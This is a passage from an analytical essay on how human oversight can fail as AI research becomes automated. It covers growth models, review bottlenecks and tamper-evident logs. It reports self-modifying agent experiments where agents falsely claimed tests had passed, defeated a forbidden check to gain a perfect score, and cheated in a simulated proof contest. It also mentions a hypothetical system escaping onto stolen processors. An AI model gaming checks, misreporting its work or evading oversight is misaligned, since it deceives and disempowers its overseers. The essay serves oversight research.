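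This is a strong argument that developers would know which large runs took place, but a weaker one that they would know why a run turned out as it did. An entry might accurately record that the automatic grader went from version 41 to version 42 without showing that version 42 gives full marks to a certain kind of wrong answer. Some improvements, such as edits to an agent's instructions and tools, need no large run. Yudkowsky also describes a system that copies itself elsewhere on the internet and runs experiments on stolen processors. The company's own accounts would then show only part of what was happening. This is a much less ordinary problem than the faulty grader, because it would require a system able and inclined to escape.

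A company can also keep a record without reading it. Suppose it logs 10,000 changes a day. If a person needs twenty seconds to read an entry, about seven people working full-time can read them all. If understanding what a change does takes half an hour, the company needs 625 people. A company that didn't employ the seven could fairly be called negligent, but that is harder to say of one that didn't employ the 625, especially if most of the changes are trivial and nobody knows in advance which ones aren't.

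A commenter in the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* gives two examples from ordinary software. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library that much of the internet relied on, went undiscovered for about two years. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool, lasted about seven years and through fourteen versions. Both programs were open source, so anyone could have read the faulty code. The commenter says only one or two people maintained the encryption library. The programmers who wrote the flaws made mistakes, but the thousands of companies that used the code without reading it were following normal practice.

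### How small faults add up

Suppose a company makes 500 important changes on the way to a new model, and each has a 0.5% chance of introducing a fault that weakens oversight, such as a filter that stops sending certain edits to a human reader. The chance that all 500 changes are free of such faults is 0.995^500, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one fault is about 92%.

Now suppose the company catches 95% of these faults in time. The chance that a given change introduces a lasting fault falls from 0.5% to 0.025%, and the chance that at least one of the 500 changes does falls to about 12%. The table shows how this second chance depends on the number of changes and the share of faults the company catches.

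| Important changes | Faults caught in time | Chance that at least one persists |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 92% |
| 500 | 50% | 71% |
| 500 | 95% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 95% | 71% |
| 5,000 | 99.5% | 12% |

These figures only illustrate the point, since the 0.5% is an assumption and one persistent fault might weaken oversight only slightly. But they show why "by default" and "by mistake" can both be true. Every fault in the example is an error, because the developers did not intend it, and without checks a competent company should expect at least one. People who say that losing oversight would take a mistake could therefore agree on every number in the first row with people who say it would happen by default.

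They might still disagree about the third row. If catching 95% of faults is part of ordinary competent work, as code review is, then the default is a 12% chance that a fault persists. If catching that many takes a special effort that companies would not otherwise make, the default is 92%. The disagreement is then about what companies normally do, which people can find out. How long the process continues also matters. At 12% per model, the chance that at least one fault persists in a series of ten models is about 71%.

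All of these calculations assume that faults in different changes are independent, and that the company is equally likely to catch a fault whatever its source. Both assumptions are doubtful when AI systems do the work. Lambert notes that similar models draw on the same range of solutions, and Salvaggio notes that AI agents typically run as many copies of one trained model. They raise this as a reason to expect slower improvement, but it also means the copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

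Shared mistakes can make a company less likely to have any faulty changes, but leave it with more of them if it does. In the extreme case, there is a 0.5% chance that one flaw in the underlying model spoils all 500 changes, and otherwise none has a fault. The average number of faults is 2.5, as before, but the chance of having any drops from 92% to 0.5%.

The bigger danger is a reviewer that shares the author's blind spots. Suppose the company measured its 95% catch rate by planting human-written faults and counting how many the AI reviewer found. If the reviewer catches only half of the faults that its own model tends to produce, the true chance that one persists is 71% rather than 12%. Adding an independent second reviewer that also caught 95% would reduce the 12% to about 0.6%. If the second reviewer were a copy of the first, it would miss the same faults and the chance would stay at 12%.

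Faults in the oversight can also make later faults harder to catch. If one gets through and lowers the catch rate from 95% to 50%, the chance that another goes uncaught over the next 500 changes rises from 12% to 71%. The company would see fewer reported problems and might well take that as a good sign.

### Normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow studied how small failures combine. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he explains that any part of a system can fail, so people add safeguards such as alarms and backups. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way nobody anticipated and defeat the safeguards. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the possibility is built into the system, not because they happen often.

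*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the two properties that Perrow held responsible for accidents. Interactive complexity is the potential for unexpected interactions that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means the parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one quickly affects the rest. In a system with both, a problem can spread before the operators understand it.

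Automated AI research could easily combine interacting faults with tight coupling. Imagine that a company's filter wrongly classes some changes to the training recipe as routine, so they skip the usual review. Staff also read a random sample of changes each week, which ought to reveal the problem, but an engineer has set the sampling tool to skip routine changes to save time. Either fault alone would do little harm, but together they mean that nobody reads the misclassified changes. If the next model starts training on the new recipe within days, the development process is also tightly coupled.

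Perrow was pessimistic about adding more safeguards, because they add complexity and encourage people to take risks. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US health agency's summary of the book, says that under Perrow's theory, a major accident in some settings becomes more likely over time whatever people do to increase safety. If AI development were such a setting, oversight would fail both by default and through errors.

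Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" disagree. They say aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some other dangerous operations have very few accidents because of habits such as making safety a shared priority, learning from near misses and having backups. If those habits work, a company that loses oversight has probably failed to adopt them. *High reliability organizations* (2019) asks whether any such practices are consistently effective, or whether the ideal is "more chimera than reality".

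Dulac and colleagues think that the reliability researchers studied the wrong systems. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough space between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake. The researchers themselves say that people in the organisations they studied know almost everything technical about what they are doing. Space Shuttle engineers, by contrast, had known for two decades that foam came off the external tank during launch, and still did not fully understand why. At any time, more than 3,000 waivers allowed the Shuttle to fly with potential problems that NASA had not completely resolved.

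AI development is more like the Shuttle programme than like air traffic control, because developers cannot fully explain the models they build. The waivers also show that an organisation can record a problem, discuss it for years and carry on. Before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, NASA gave employees a screensaver that counted down to a space station milestone, which probably discouraged them from asking for a delay.

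Dulac and colleagues also disagree with Perrow's pessimism, arguing that he considered only backups, when engineers can also remove hazards, simplify a design or loosen the coupling between its parts. Some protections, such as lifeboats, work even if nobody foresaw the cause of the accident. An AI company could loosen the coupling by leaving time between finishing a model and using it to build the next. Its nearest equivalent to a lifeboat is probably an older, better-understood model that it can go back to without first working out which change went wrong. Going back would mean losing some or all of the progress made since, so managers would also need to decide in advance how much evidence of a problem is enough to justify it.

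## What growth models imply about the time left to notice

As research speeds up, leaving time between one AI model and the next becomes more useful, but it also means giving up more progress. Economists have models of how AI research could speed itself up, and METR researchers co-wrote a paper that works through several. METR (2026) says it wants to forecast capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years and may be about to grow faster. The economic models can also show how much progress would take place while people were still finding out what the last change did.

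### How research speeds up or fades

In the standard model, *A* stands for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues write the rate at which software improves as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Twice as many researchers usually produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly the problems get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls these effects "stepping on toes" and "fishing out".

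Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *E*^λ / *A*^β. With a fixed human staff, *E* stays the same while *A* rises, so growth slows. But if AI systems do all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are greater than 1 and slows if they are less than 1.

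Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research and found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality doubles the workforce. With these values, the larger workforce multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6, while harder problems cut it roughly in half. On balance the pace rises by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

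Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation also takes that long, progress will be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace will then take about five weeks. This assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else limits research.

The estimates of *r* are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so two of them include values at which progress would slow down. Small differences in *r* also change the timing a lot. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress increases tenfold in about 9 months with an *r* of 1.9, but takes about 31 months to do so with an *r* of 1.2. With an *r* of 0.7, the pace halves after about 19 months.

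The average λ of 1.40 is also oddly high, because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the same model with λ no larger than 1, because of stepping on toes. Computing power may have grown along with the number of researchers, in which case the estimate may include progress that came from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect it to push estimates of *r* upwards. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would be just under 1 and there would be no acceleration. If *r* stayed at about 1.4 but λ were 1, the tenfold pace would still arrive, but after about 23 months instead of 17.

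Other errors could go the opposite way. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, or in the tools around it, and a more capable model may be worth more than a larger number of mediocre ones. Ho and Whitfill used the number of authors on published papers as their count of researchers, which could bias the result in either direction. Economists have tested these equations mainly on industries that grow by a few per cent a year. The 17-month figure is therefore better read as an example of what a moderately high *r* would do than as a forecast.

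### Four sources of friction

The model already includes diminishing returns, as β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and balancing model size against the amount of data. Diminishing returns can have a large effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that fitting a century of general technological progress into a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort over that decade, though research effort grows by far more than that in its conservative scenario for AI.

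Computing power is a more serious objection, because AI researchers need it for experiments as well as for running themselves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use σ (sigma) to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and an explosion is at least possible. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of computers caps research however many AI researchers there are. Software progress could then explode only if ideas became easier to find over time, and in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

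The evidence on σ is mixed. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that there would be no software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and they may learn to do it better. Scarce computing power wouldn't necessarily help the people overseeing the work, because retraining a model to check the effect of a change uses the same computers.

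Training data could run short too. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models now learn largely from their own attempts, which software can grade. AI research is fairly well suited to this method, since an agent can test a change quickly and see whether it helped, but biology may need slow real-world experiments. AI systems could therefore get much better at building AI before they get much better at anything outsiders would notice.

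Some research tasks may stay hard to automate. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research capacity eventually grows at the smaller of two rates: the growth rate of effective computing power, and a rate that depends on how quickly the share of tasks only people can do shrinks. So if a company permanently reserved a necessary step for people, such as approving each change before the next began, that share would stop shrinking and the explosion would not happen. Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks will resist automation. Even complete automation might not produce an explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether AI could keep accelerating AI progress with no growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching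 the threshold for this, whereas Naam estimates that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak.

The remaining friction is the time that some processes take, above all training runs. More efficient training would shorten the run needed to reach a given level of ability, but there is no direct evidence on how much shorter it could get.

### How short the loop can get

Ord focuses on this last friction. In Chan and colleagues' equation, improvement is continuous, and software quality eventually reaches infinity if *r* is above 1. With the average estimates, this happens after 19 months, only two months after the pace reaches ten times its starting value. Nobody, including Chan and colleagues, believes this would really happen, so the equation must stop being accurate at some point before then.

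Ord's explanation is that real self-improvement happens in steps. An AI system makes an improvement, and the better system can begin on the next one only after that improvement takes effect. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of steps fit into a year, and each adds a limited amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the steps shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which computing speed doubles in two years, then in one, then in six months, and the infinite series ends after four years.

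Generation times depend on what is being improved. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but improving the main training process takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because they cover only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI took over the work, continue at a very fast but steady exponential rate once the generation time couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off.

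This makes the most extreme curves less likely, but people could still struggle to keep up. Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. If generation time is fixed, faster research also means a larger change between generations. If a training run still takes three months and research is going ten times as fast, each new model reflects two and a half years of progress at the old pace, with no intermediate model for people to learn from.

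Measuring growth may not settle which curve a company is on. Suppose a capability measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the acceleration would be much milder than an explosion towards infinity, even though the first few months look like the start of one. Ord concludes that returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without confidence in the form of the equation. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how often people have a chance to step in.

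### From pace to reaction time

If progress runs at *s* times the old rate and a check takes time *L*, then by the time anyone knows the result, there has been as much progress as the old rate would have produced in *s* × *L*. A quarterly report covers three months of progress at the old rate. If the rate doubles, as one assessment of Anthropic suggests it already has, the report covers six months' worth, and if it rises tenfold, two and a half years' worth. At the tenfold rate, more than a year's worth of progress would happen in the six weeks that an earlier example allowed for tracing a fault.

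This calculation treats the pace as constant during the check. If the pace is still rising, people fall further behind. The table starts at full automation and uses the average values of λ and β above and the 4.5-month first doubling.

| Months since full automation | Pace compared with the start | Progress during a three-month check that begins then, in months at the starting pace |
|---|---|---|
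| 0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 10.6 |
| 15 | 4.8 | 26 |

Not much seems wrong in the first nine months, because the pace hasn't yet doubled. With measurements as rough as the current ones, staff could reasonably disagree about whether it has changed at all in the first three or four months. After a year the acceleration is plain, but by the time a check begun then is finished, the pace is nearly five times its original value. A check begun at month 17, when the pace reaches ten times its original value, would finish after the curve goes to infinity, which is a good reason to stop trusting the curve. If growth instead settled at a steady tenfold pace, as in Ord's account, the simple *s* × *L* would apply again.

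On these assumptions, a company has roughly a year to notice and respond, and most of the evidence arrives towards the end of it. A lower *r* would give it longer. The year is useful only if the company has agreed in advance what it will do. A manager who waits for convincing evidence before starting to design a slower review process will probably finish too late to use it.

Reliable AI tools could shorten *L*, but they would help less with checks for problems that take time to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies test each new model for a fixed minimum period before using it internally for anything else. The period might start at 10 days and rise to as many as 90, because more capable models have begun to show problems that short tests easily miss. These can occur when many agents work together, or when one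 agent works on a long task or relies on its memory. If the testing period did lengthen as models improved, *L* would grow at the same time as *s*.

Progress at the old rate is an imperfect measure of how far behind people are. Tracing a fault in the grader may take six weeks, whether the models built in the meantime are slightly or much better. The fault becomes harder to trace if the faster pace comes from making more changes, but perhaps not much harder if it comes from a few very good ones. In either case, leaving the fault in place becomes more dangerous because the models that inherit it are more capable.

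### The limit that human review sets

People can also limit how fast development goes. A development cycle might take 100 days, with 20 spent waiting for people to read results, approve changes and decide what to try next, and 80 spent on coding, experiments and training. If AI makes the coding, experiments and training ten times faster, they take 8 days and the whole cycle takes 28, so development is only about 3.6 times as fast.

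This is Amdahl's law again, with the human steps as the part that does not speed up. If they take a share *h* of the cycle, and everything else runs *k* times faster, the speed-up is

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/*h* and can never exceed it. The table shows how much speed each amount of human review allows.

| Human share of the cycle (*h*) | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
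|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A company that starts with *h* at 20% cannot make development ten times as fast by improving its AI systems alone. Even if the rest of the work took no time, development would be only five times as fast. To reach a tenfold pace, the company would also have to remove people from most of the steps where work now waits for them. The incentive to do so grows as the systems improve, because people become the obvious cause of delay. They account for a fifth of the time in the original cycle, but 20 days out of 28 after the speed-up.

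The limit applies to the number of cycles, but progress also depends on how much each cycle achieves. With 28-day cycles, a company could still reach a tenfold pace if each cycle brought about 2.8 times as much improvement as before. People would still be part of the process, but they would have the same 20 days to understand a much bigger improvement. This matters more if a bigger improvement takes longer to understand, as it usually does when it consists of many changes.

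Reviewing in parallel removes the limit that waiting for review puts on *s*. If the next cycle starts while people are still reading about the last one, the 20 days of review no longer add to its length, and a new cycle can begin every 8 days. But people then learn about a fault two and a half cycles after it went in, when later work may already depend on it, and *s* × *L* can grow with the pace. The company also needs enough reviewers to work on two or three cycles at once.

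Sampling avoids this by shortening the human step. If people read one change in twenty and this takes one day instead of 20, the cycle takes 9 days, and development is about 11 times as fast as it was originally. Nobody reads the other 95% of the changes. This may be a sensible trade, and auditors in other fields routinely make it, but it is a different kind of oversight from approving each change.

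A forecast of a very fast takeoff normally implies that people will review less, or will review after the fact. Someone who expects progress at ten times the pace, with people still approving every important step, has to explain how each step would achieve so much more. For the same reason, evidence that companies are firmly committed to keeping people in those steps would count against the fastest scenarios.

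A company can also lose oversight without developing much faster. If the company in the example dropped all its human review and accelerated nothing else, the cycle would shrink from 100 days to 80, and development would be only 25% faster, but the company would have given up just as much oversight as one in the middle of an explosion. Slow progress is therefore no evidence that people are still checking the work. Neither company has to make a mistake to lose oversight. Managers who know the figures in the table can cut the human share deliberately because they want faster development.

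### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted it. He considers six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

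The effect on capabilities appears to be much smaller. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the group's modelling puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The main reason seems to be that Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff and AI systems can keep finding improvements with the models they already have, and the postponed run can then use those improvements.

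Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, as an experiment, and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects these waits to matter more. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, on the generous assumption that the wait applied to every small improvement from January 2027. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain the modest effect similarly, saying that research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their results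 don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both rest on the same project's modelling, and the figures would differ if *r* were lower.

A delay can help oversight even if it hardly postpones anything, as long as it lets a check finish before the model being checked has helped to build the next one. If a fault takes six weeks to trace, a 14-day wait would be too short to find it, but a 60-day wait would leave a couple of weeks to decide what to do. The six-week training delay gives Anthropic's staff a similar chance to examine what they have before a large run builds on it, though they have to use the time for that. Research also continues during the delay, so the list of changes waiting to go into the January run keeps growing.

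## Experiments with self-modifying agents, and what records of their changes can show

A delay before the next training run helps oversight only if staff can use the time to find out what changed. Researchers have worked on a similar problem by letting agents rewrite their own code and recording the changes. These experiments are tiny compared with a company's development process, but outsiders can study them in detail, and in several of them people had to trace what went wrong.

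### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a single coding agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. The agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round, a selection program picked a parent from the archive of existing agents. It favoured agents with high scores and few working descendants, but any agent could be picked. The parent read the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposed one new feature, such as a more precise way to edit files. It then received that proposal as a programming task and carried it out on its own code.

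The program evaluates the new agent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. The agent gets 10 tasks, then 50 more if it passes the first stage, and another 140 if it looks like one of the best so far. The program archives agents that run and can still edit code and discards the rest, so the archive holds every working version but not quite every attempt.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Current models score far higher with simple harnesses, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

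In the comparison runs, progress soon tapered off when the original agent did all the rewriting. When the program kept only the latest version, one bad edit made later progress harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them. So the archive that people used for oversight also made the agents better, which gives a company a commercial reason to keep one.

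The agents could edit only their own code, which did not include the selection program or the rules for keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues left those fixed to save computing power, and suggest that future agents could modify them too. The system could then change its own record. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system can revise its own auditing or rollback procedures, later revisions may weaken oversight.

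The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. This also makes record-keeping harder, because an archive that saved one version per task would miss the versions in between.

### A perfect score from a defeated check

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long history to read, it tended to write that it had run a program's tests and that they had all passed, although it had not run them. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by one of the organisations behind the project, the invented results became part of the text that the agent read next, so it carried on as if its changes had passed the tests.

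Zhang and colleagues used the machine to look for a solution to the problem. They scored each agent on three tasks, and an agent earned the maximum score of 2 if it made no false claims and used tools every time it called the model. Across 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means. Another reached 2 after only two changes in its line of descent, but it had defeated the check for false claims instead of solving the problem. The researchers had explicitly forbidden the change it used to do this.

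Sakana AI credits the archive with letting the researchers catch this quickly. Anyone who doubted the score could read the last few versions of the code and see what each change had done. But this agent had the best score of the run, so somebody had to distrust the score before the record was useful. It also helped that there were only two changes to read.

The flawed measure was a human error in a narrow sense, because it rewarded something its designers did not intend. They could have prevented this failure by keeping everything the check relied on out of the agent's reach. But they were not careless. They had found that agents defeated the check more often when they could see its code, so they hid the code. They also knew that measures like this encourage cheating, and they accepted the risk that this one would have some gap. They ran the experiment in a sandbox, where a failure would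 do little harm and they could learn from it.

A fault can also persist after its cause is removed. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of rewriting. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks in the benchmark that led the first agent to add a standing instruction to skip a routine security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, and continued to do so after more rounds on a clean benchmark. With a version history, a developer could find the round in which the instruction appeared and list every version descended from it.

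### Seven accepted changes

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents that do AI research. The system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a measurable target and a fixed budget, and edits the code until the money runs out. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on data the agent has never seen. In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and scores of earlier research agents and proposes a rewrite of the best one. The rewrite replaces that agent only if it gets a higher average score on the hidden data.

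Srikanth and colleagues chose the goal and the tasks, which involved training models, designing algorithms for contest problems and improving other agents' harnesses. They also set the budgets and the rule for accepting a rewrite. Within those limits, the outer agent could change almost anything about how the research agent worked, including its memory, its instructions and how it chose which solution to develop further.

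Running on its own for eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco AI, the company behind the experiment, had developed over two years. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection.

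| Benchmark | Original agent | After seven rewrites | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests, rating) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests, percentile) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecasting skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (improvement on research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The modified agent clearly outperforms the human-built agent on the algorithm contests, but its lead on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench is too small to mean much. Its gains over the original agent are more convincing and extend to weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks.

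To test whether the loop would speed up, Srikanth and colleagues took an agent from the middle of the run and had it do the rewriting. Over three runs of 50 steps, the best grade ended at 0.780 on average, against 0.782 when the human-built agent did the rewriting. They call the result inconclusive. The experiment shows that agents can improve research agents, but not that improved agents are better at making such improvements.

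Cheating became less common during the run. The researchers asked agents to speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the gains held up inside a real training program. The share of cases in which the gain mostly vanished or the code crashed fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. Nobody had selected for this directly, but the hidden scores probably helped. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current best on the scores agents could see, so a system that selected rewrites by those scores would have accepted them.

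Besides the winning code, the researchers kept records that let them list rejected proposals with their grades, quote the outer agent's reasons for a change, and rebuild the text each agent had read at every step. They could use these records to test what the accepted changes did. For example, the final agent had a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule over their saved runs, they found that it had never changed a choice, though it would have looked like a sensible precaution to a reviewer who saw only the code.

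Another accepted change affected the scoring itself. On one task, the scoring script failed on every test case if any one of them failed, presumably because of a coding mistake. The final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the broken evaluation when it might have exploited it. But the repair would tend to raise the agent's grade, so it is weak evidence about what an agent would do if a repair lowered its grade. The patch also changed how people measure the agent, and they had to read it to know that it was harmless.

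Even with these records, Srikanth and colleagues call the agents "complex and difficult to interpret". They cannot tell which parts improved performance and which are left over from earlier rounds. But they know exactly what changed, because only seven rewrites were accepted, all in code that a person can read.

Finding out would take more experiments. The original run graded a proposal about every two hours. At that rate, removing each of the seven changes in turn and grading the result would take a little over half a day, but this would miss changes that matter only in combination. Grading all 128 combinations of the seven changes would take about ten days, longer than the original run. With fourteen changes, it would take about three and a half years. These figures are rough, because later rewrites may depend on earlier ones and noisy grades need repeating. Nobody had to make a mistake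 for this gap in understanding to arise. The loop worked as its designers intended, and they had not required anyone to understand a change before it was accepted.

### A hundred agents at a mathematics conference

None of these experiments depended on people reading the records within minutes. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred agents into a simulated mathematics conference where they earned credit for proofs. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) recounts that one agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing. Other agents adopted it, some reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The rest of the contest had collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, and people read the complaints after the contest was over.

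The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that 9% of the agents dismissed the rules outright, and another 5% refused to cheat at first and then joined in. Twenty-four per cent objected. The other 62% never noticed and kept working on hard proofs until there were no problems left. More agents objected than cheated, but this made no difference to the outcome.

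The shared record was complete and open, which helps investigators, but it also helped the cheating spread. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a library. Agents that searched the library for good techniques found the worthless proofs, worked out how they had earned credit, and wrote the method into their own notes.

The conference was documented well enough for people to reconstruct what had happened, but it was opaque for the purpose of oversight because nobody found out in time to act. The gap in the proof checker was an error, since the organisers did not intend to reward empty proofs. The unread complaints are harder to classify. Researchers can reasonably let an isolated experiment run its course and read the messages later. Managers would be accepting a risk if they ran real development this way, knowing that people looked at complaints once a day and that agents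 could do a lot of damage in an hour.

A company could reduce this risk by automatically pausing the work when several agents complain about the same thing. False complaints would then delay the work, and some agents might learn to make them. But a short unnecessary pause usually does less harm than leaving a valid complaint until the next day.

### Making a record hard to alter

In all of these cases, investigators could trust that nobody had changed the record afterwards. They could be less sure of that in a company where agents have access to the systems that store it. Programmers normally keep a version history, which stores each saved version of the code with its date, its author and its changes from the previous version. By itself, this history is only a set of files that someone with enough access can alter.

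The usual protection is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry and on the previous fingerprint, so altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it.

A toy version can be worked out by hand. The starting fingerprint is 100. To get each new fingerprint, we multiply the previous one by 7, add the number in the new entry and keep the last three digits. If the first entry is 30, its fingerprint is 700 + 30 = 730. If the second is 42, the sum is 5,110 + 42 = 5,152, so its fingerprint is 152. The last column of the table shows what happens if somebody later changes the second entry to 41.

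| Log entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after changing 42 to 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning-rate setting | 30 | 730 | 730 |
| 2. Grader version | 42 | 152 | 151 |
| 3. Practice problems added | 615 | 679 | 672 |
| 4. Tools enabled | 8 | 761 | 712 |

If the forger changes only the entry, its stored fingerprint of 152 no longer matches. Correcting that to 151 makes the third entry's fingerprint wrong, and so on down the chain. The forger could recalculate all of them, but then the chain would end in 712 instead of 761. Anyone who had written down 761 would know that something had changed, though not yet which entry.

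The forger can get around the toy rule by also changing the third entry from 615 to 622, which returns its fingerprint to 679 and leaves the chain ending in 761 as before. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 prevent this, because nobody has published a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint as a given one. Even with a good hash function, somebody must keep the latest fingerprint where the forger cannot reach it. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) proposes keeping a copy of the record outside the company.

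An append-only log lets people and programs add entries but not edit or remove them. Hash chains make any edits or removals detectable if somebody checks. Digital signatures also record who approved an entry. The signer uses a secret key to sign a file's fingerprint, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file has not changed since. If a company signs every dataset, grader and piece of training code it approves, it can configure the training system not to start with anything unsigned. This addresses Pu and colleagues' concern that the system in use may differ from the one reviewers approved.

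A signature on a file does not show that anyone understood the file or that its contents are good. If an agent can use the signing key, the signature does not even show that a person approved the file.

### Rebuilding a system from its record

A stronger test of a record is whether somebody else can use it to produce the same system. In ordinary software, a build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets a program that is identical, bit for bit. If the published program differs from the one that outsiders build, something happened that the record does not show. For example, an intruder may have tampered with the computer that built the published version.

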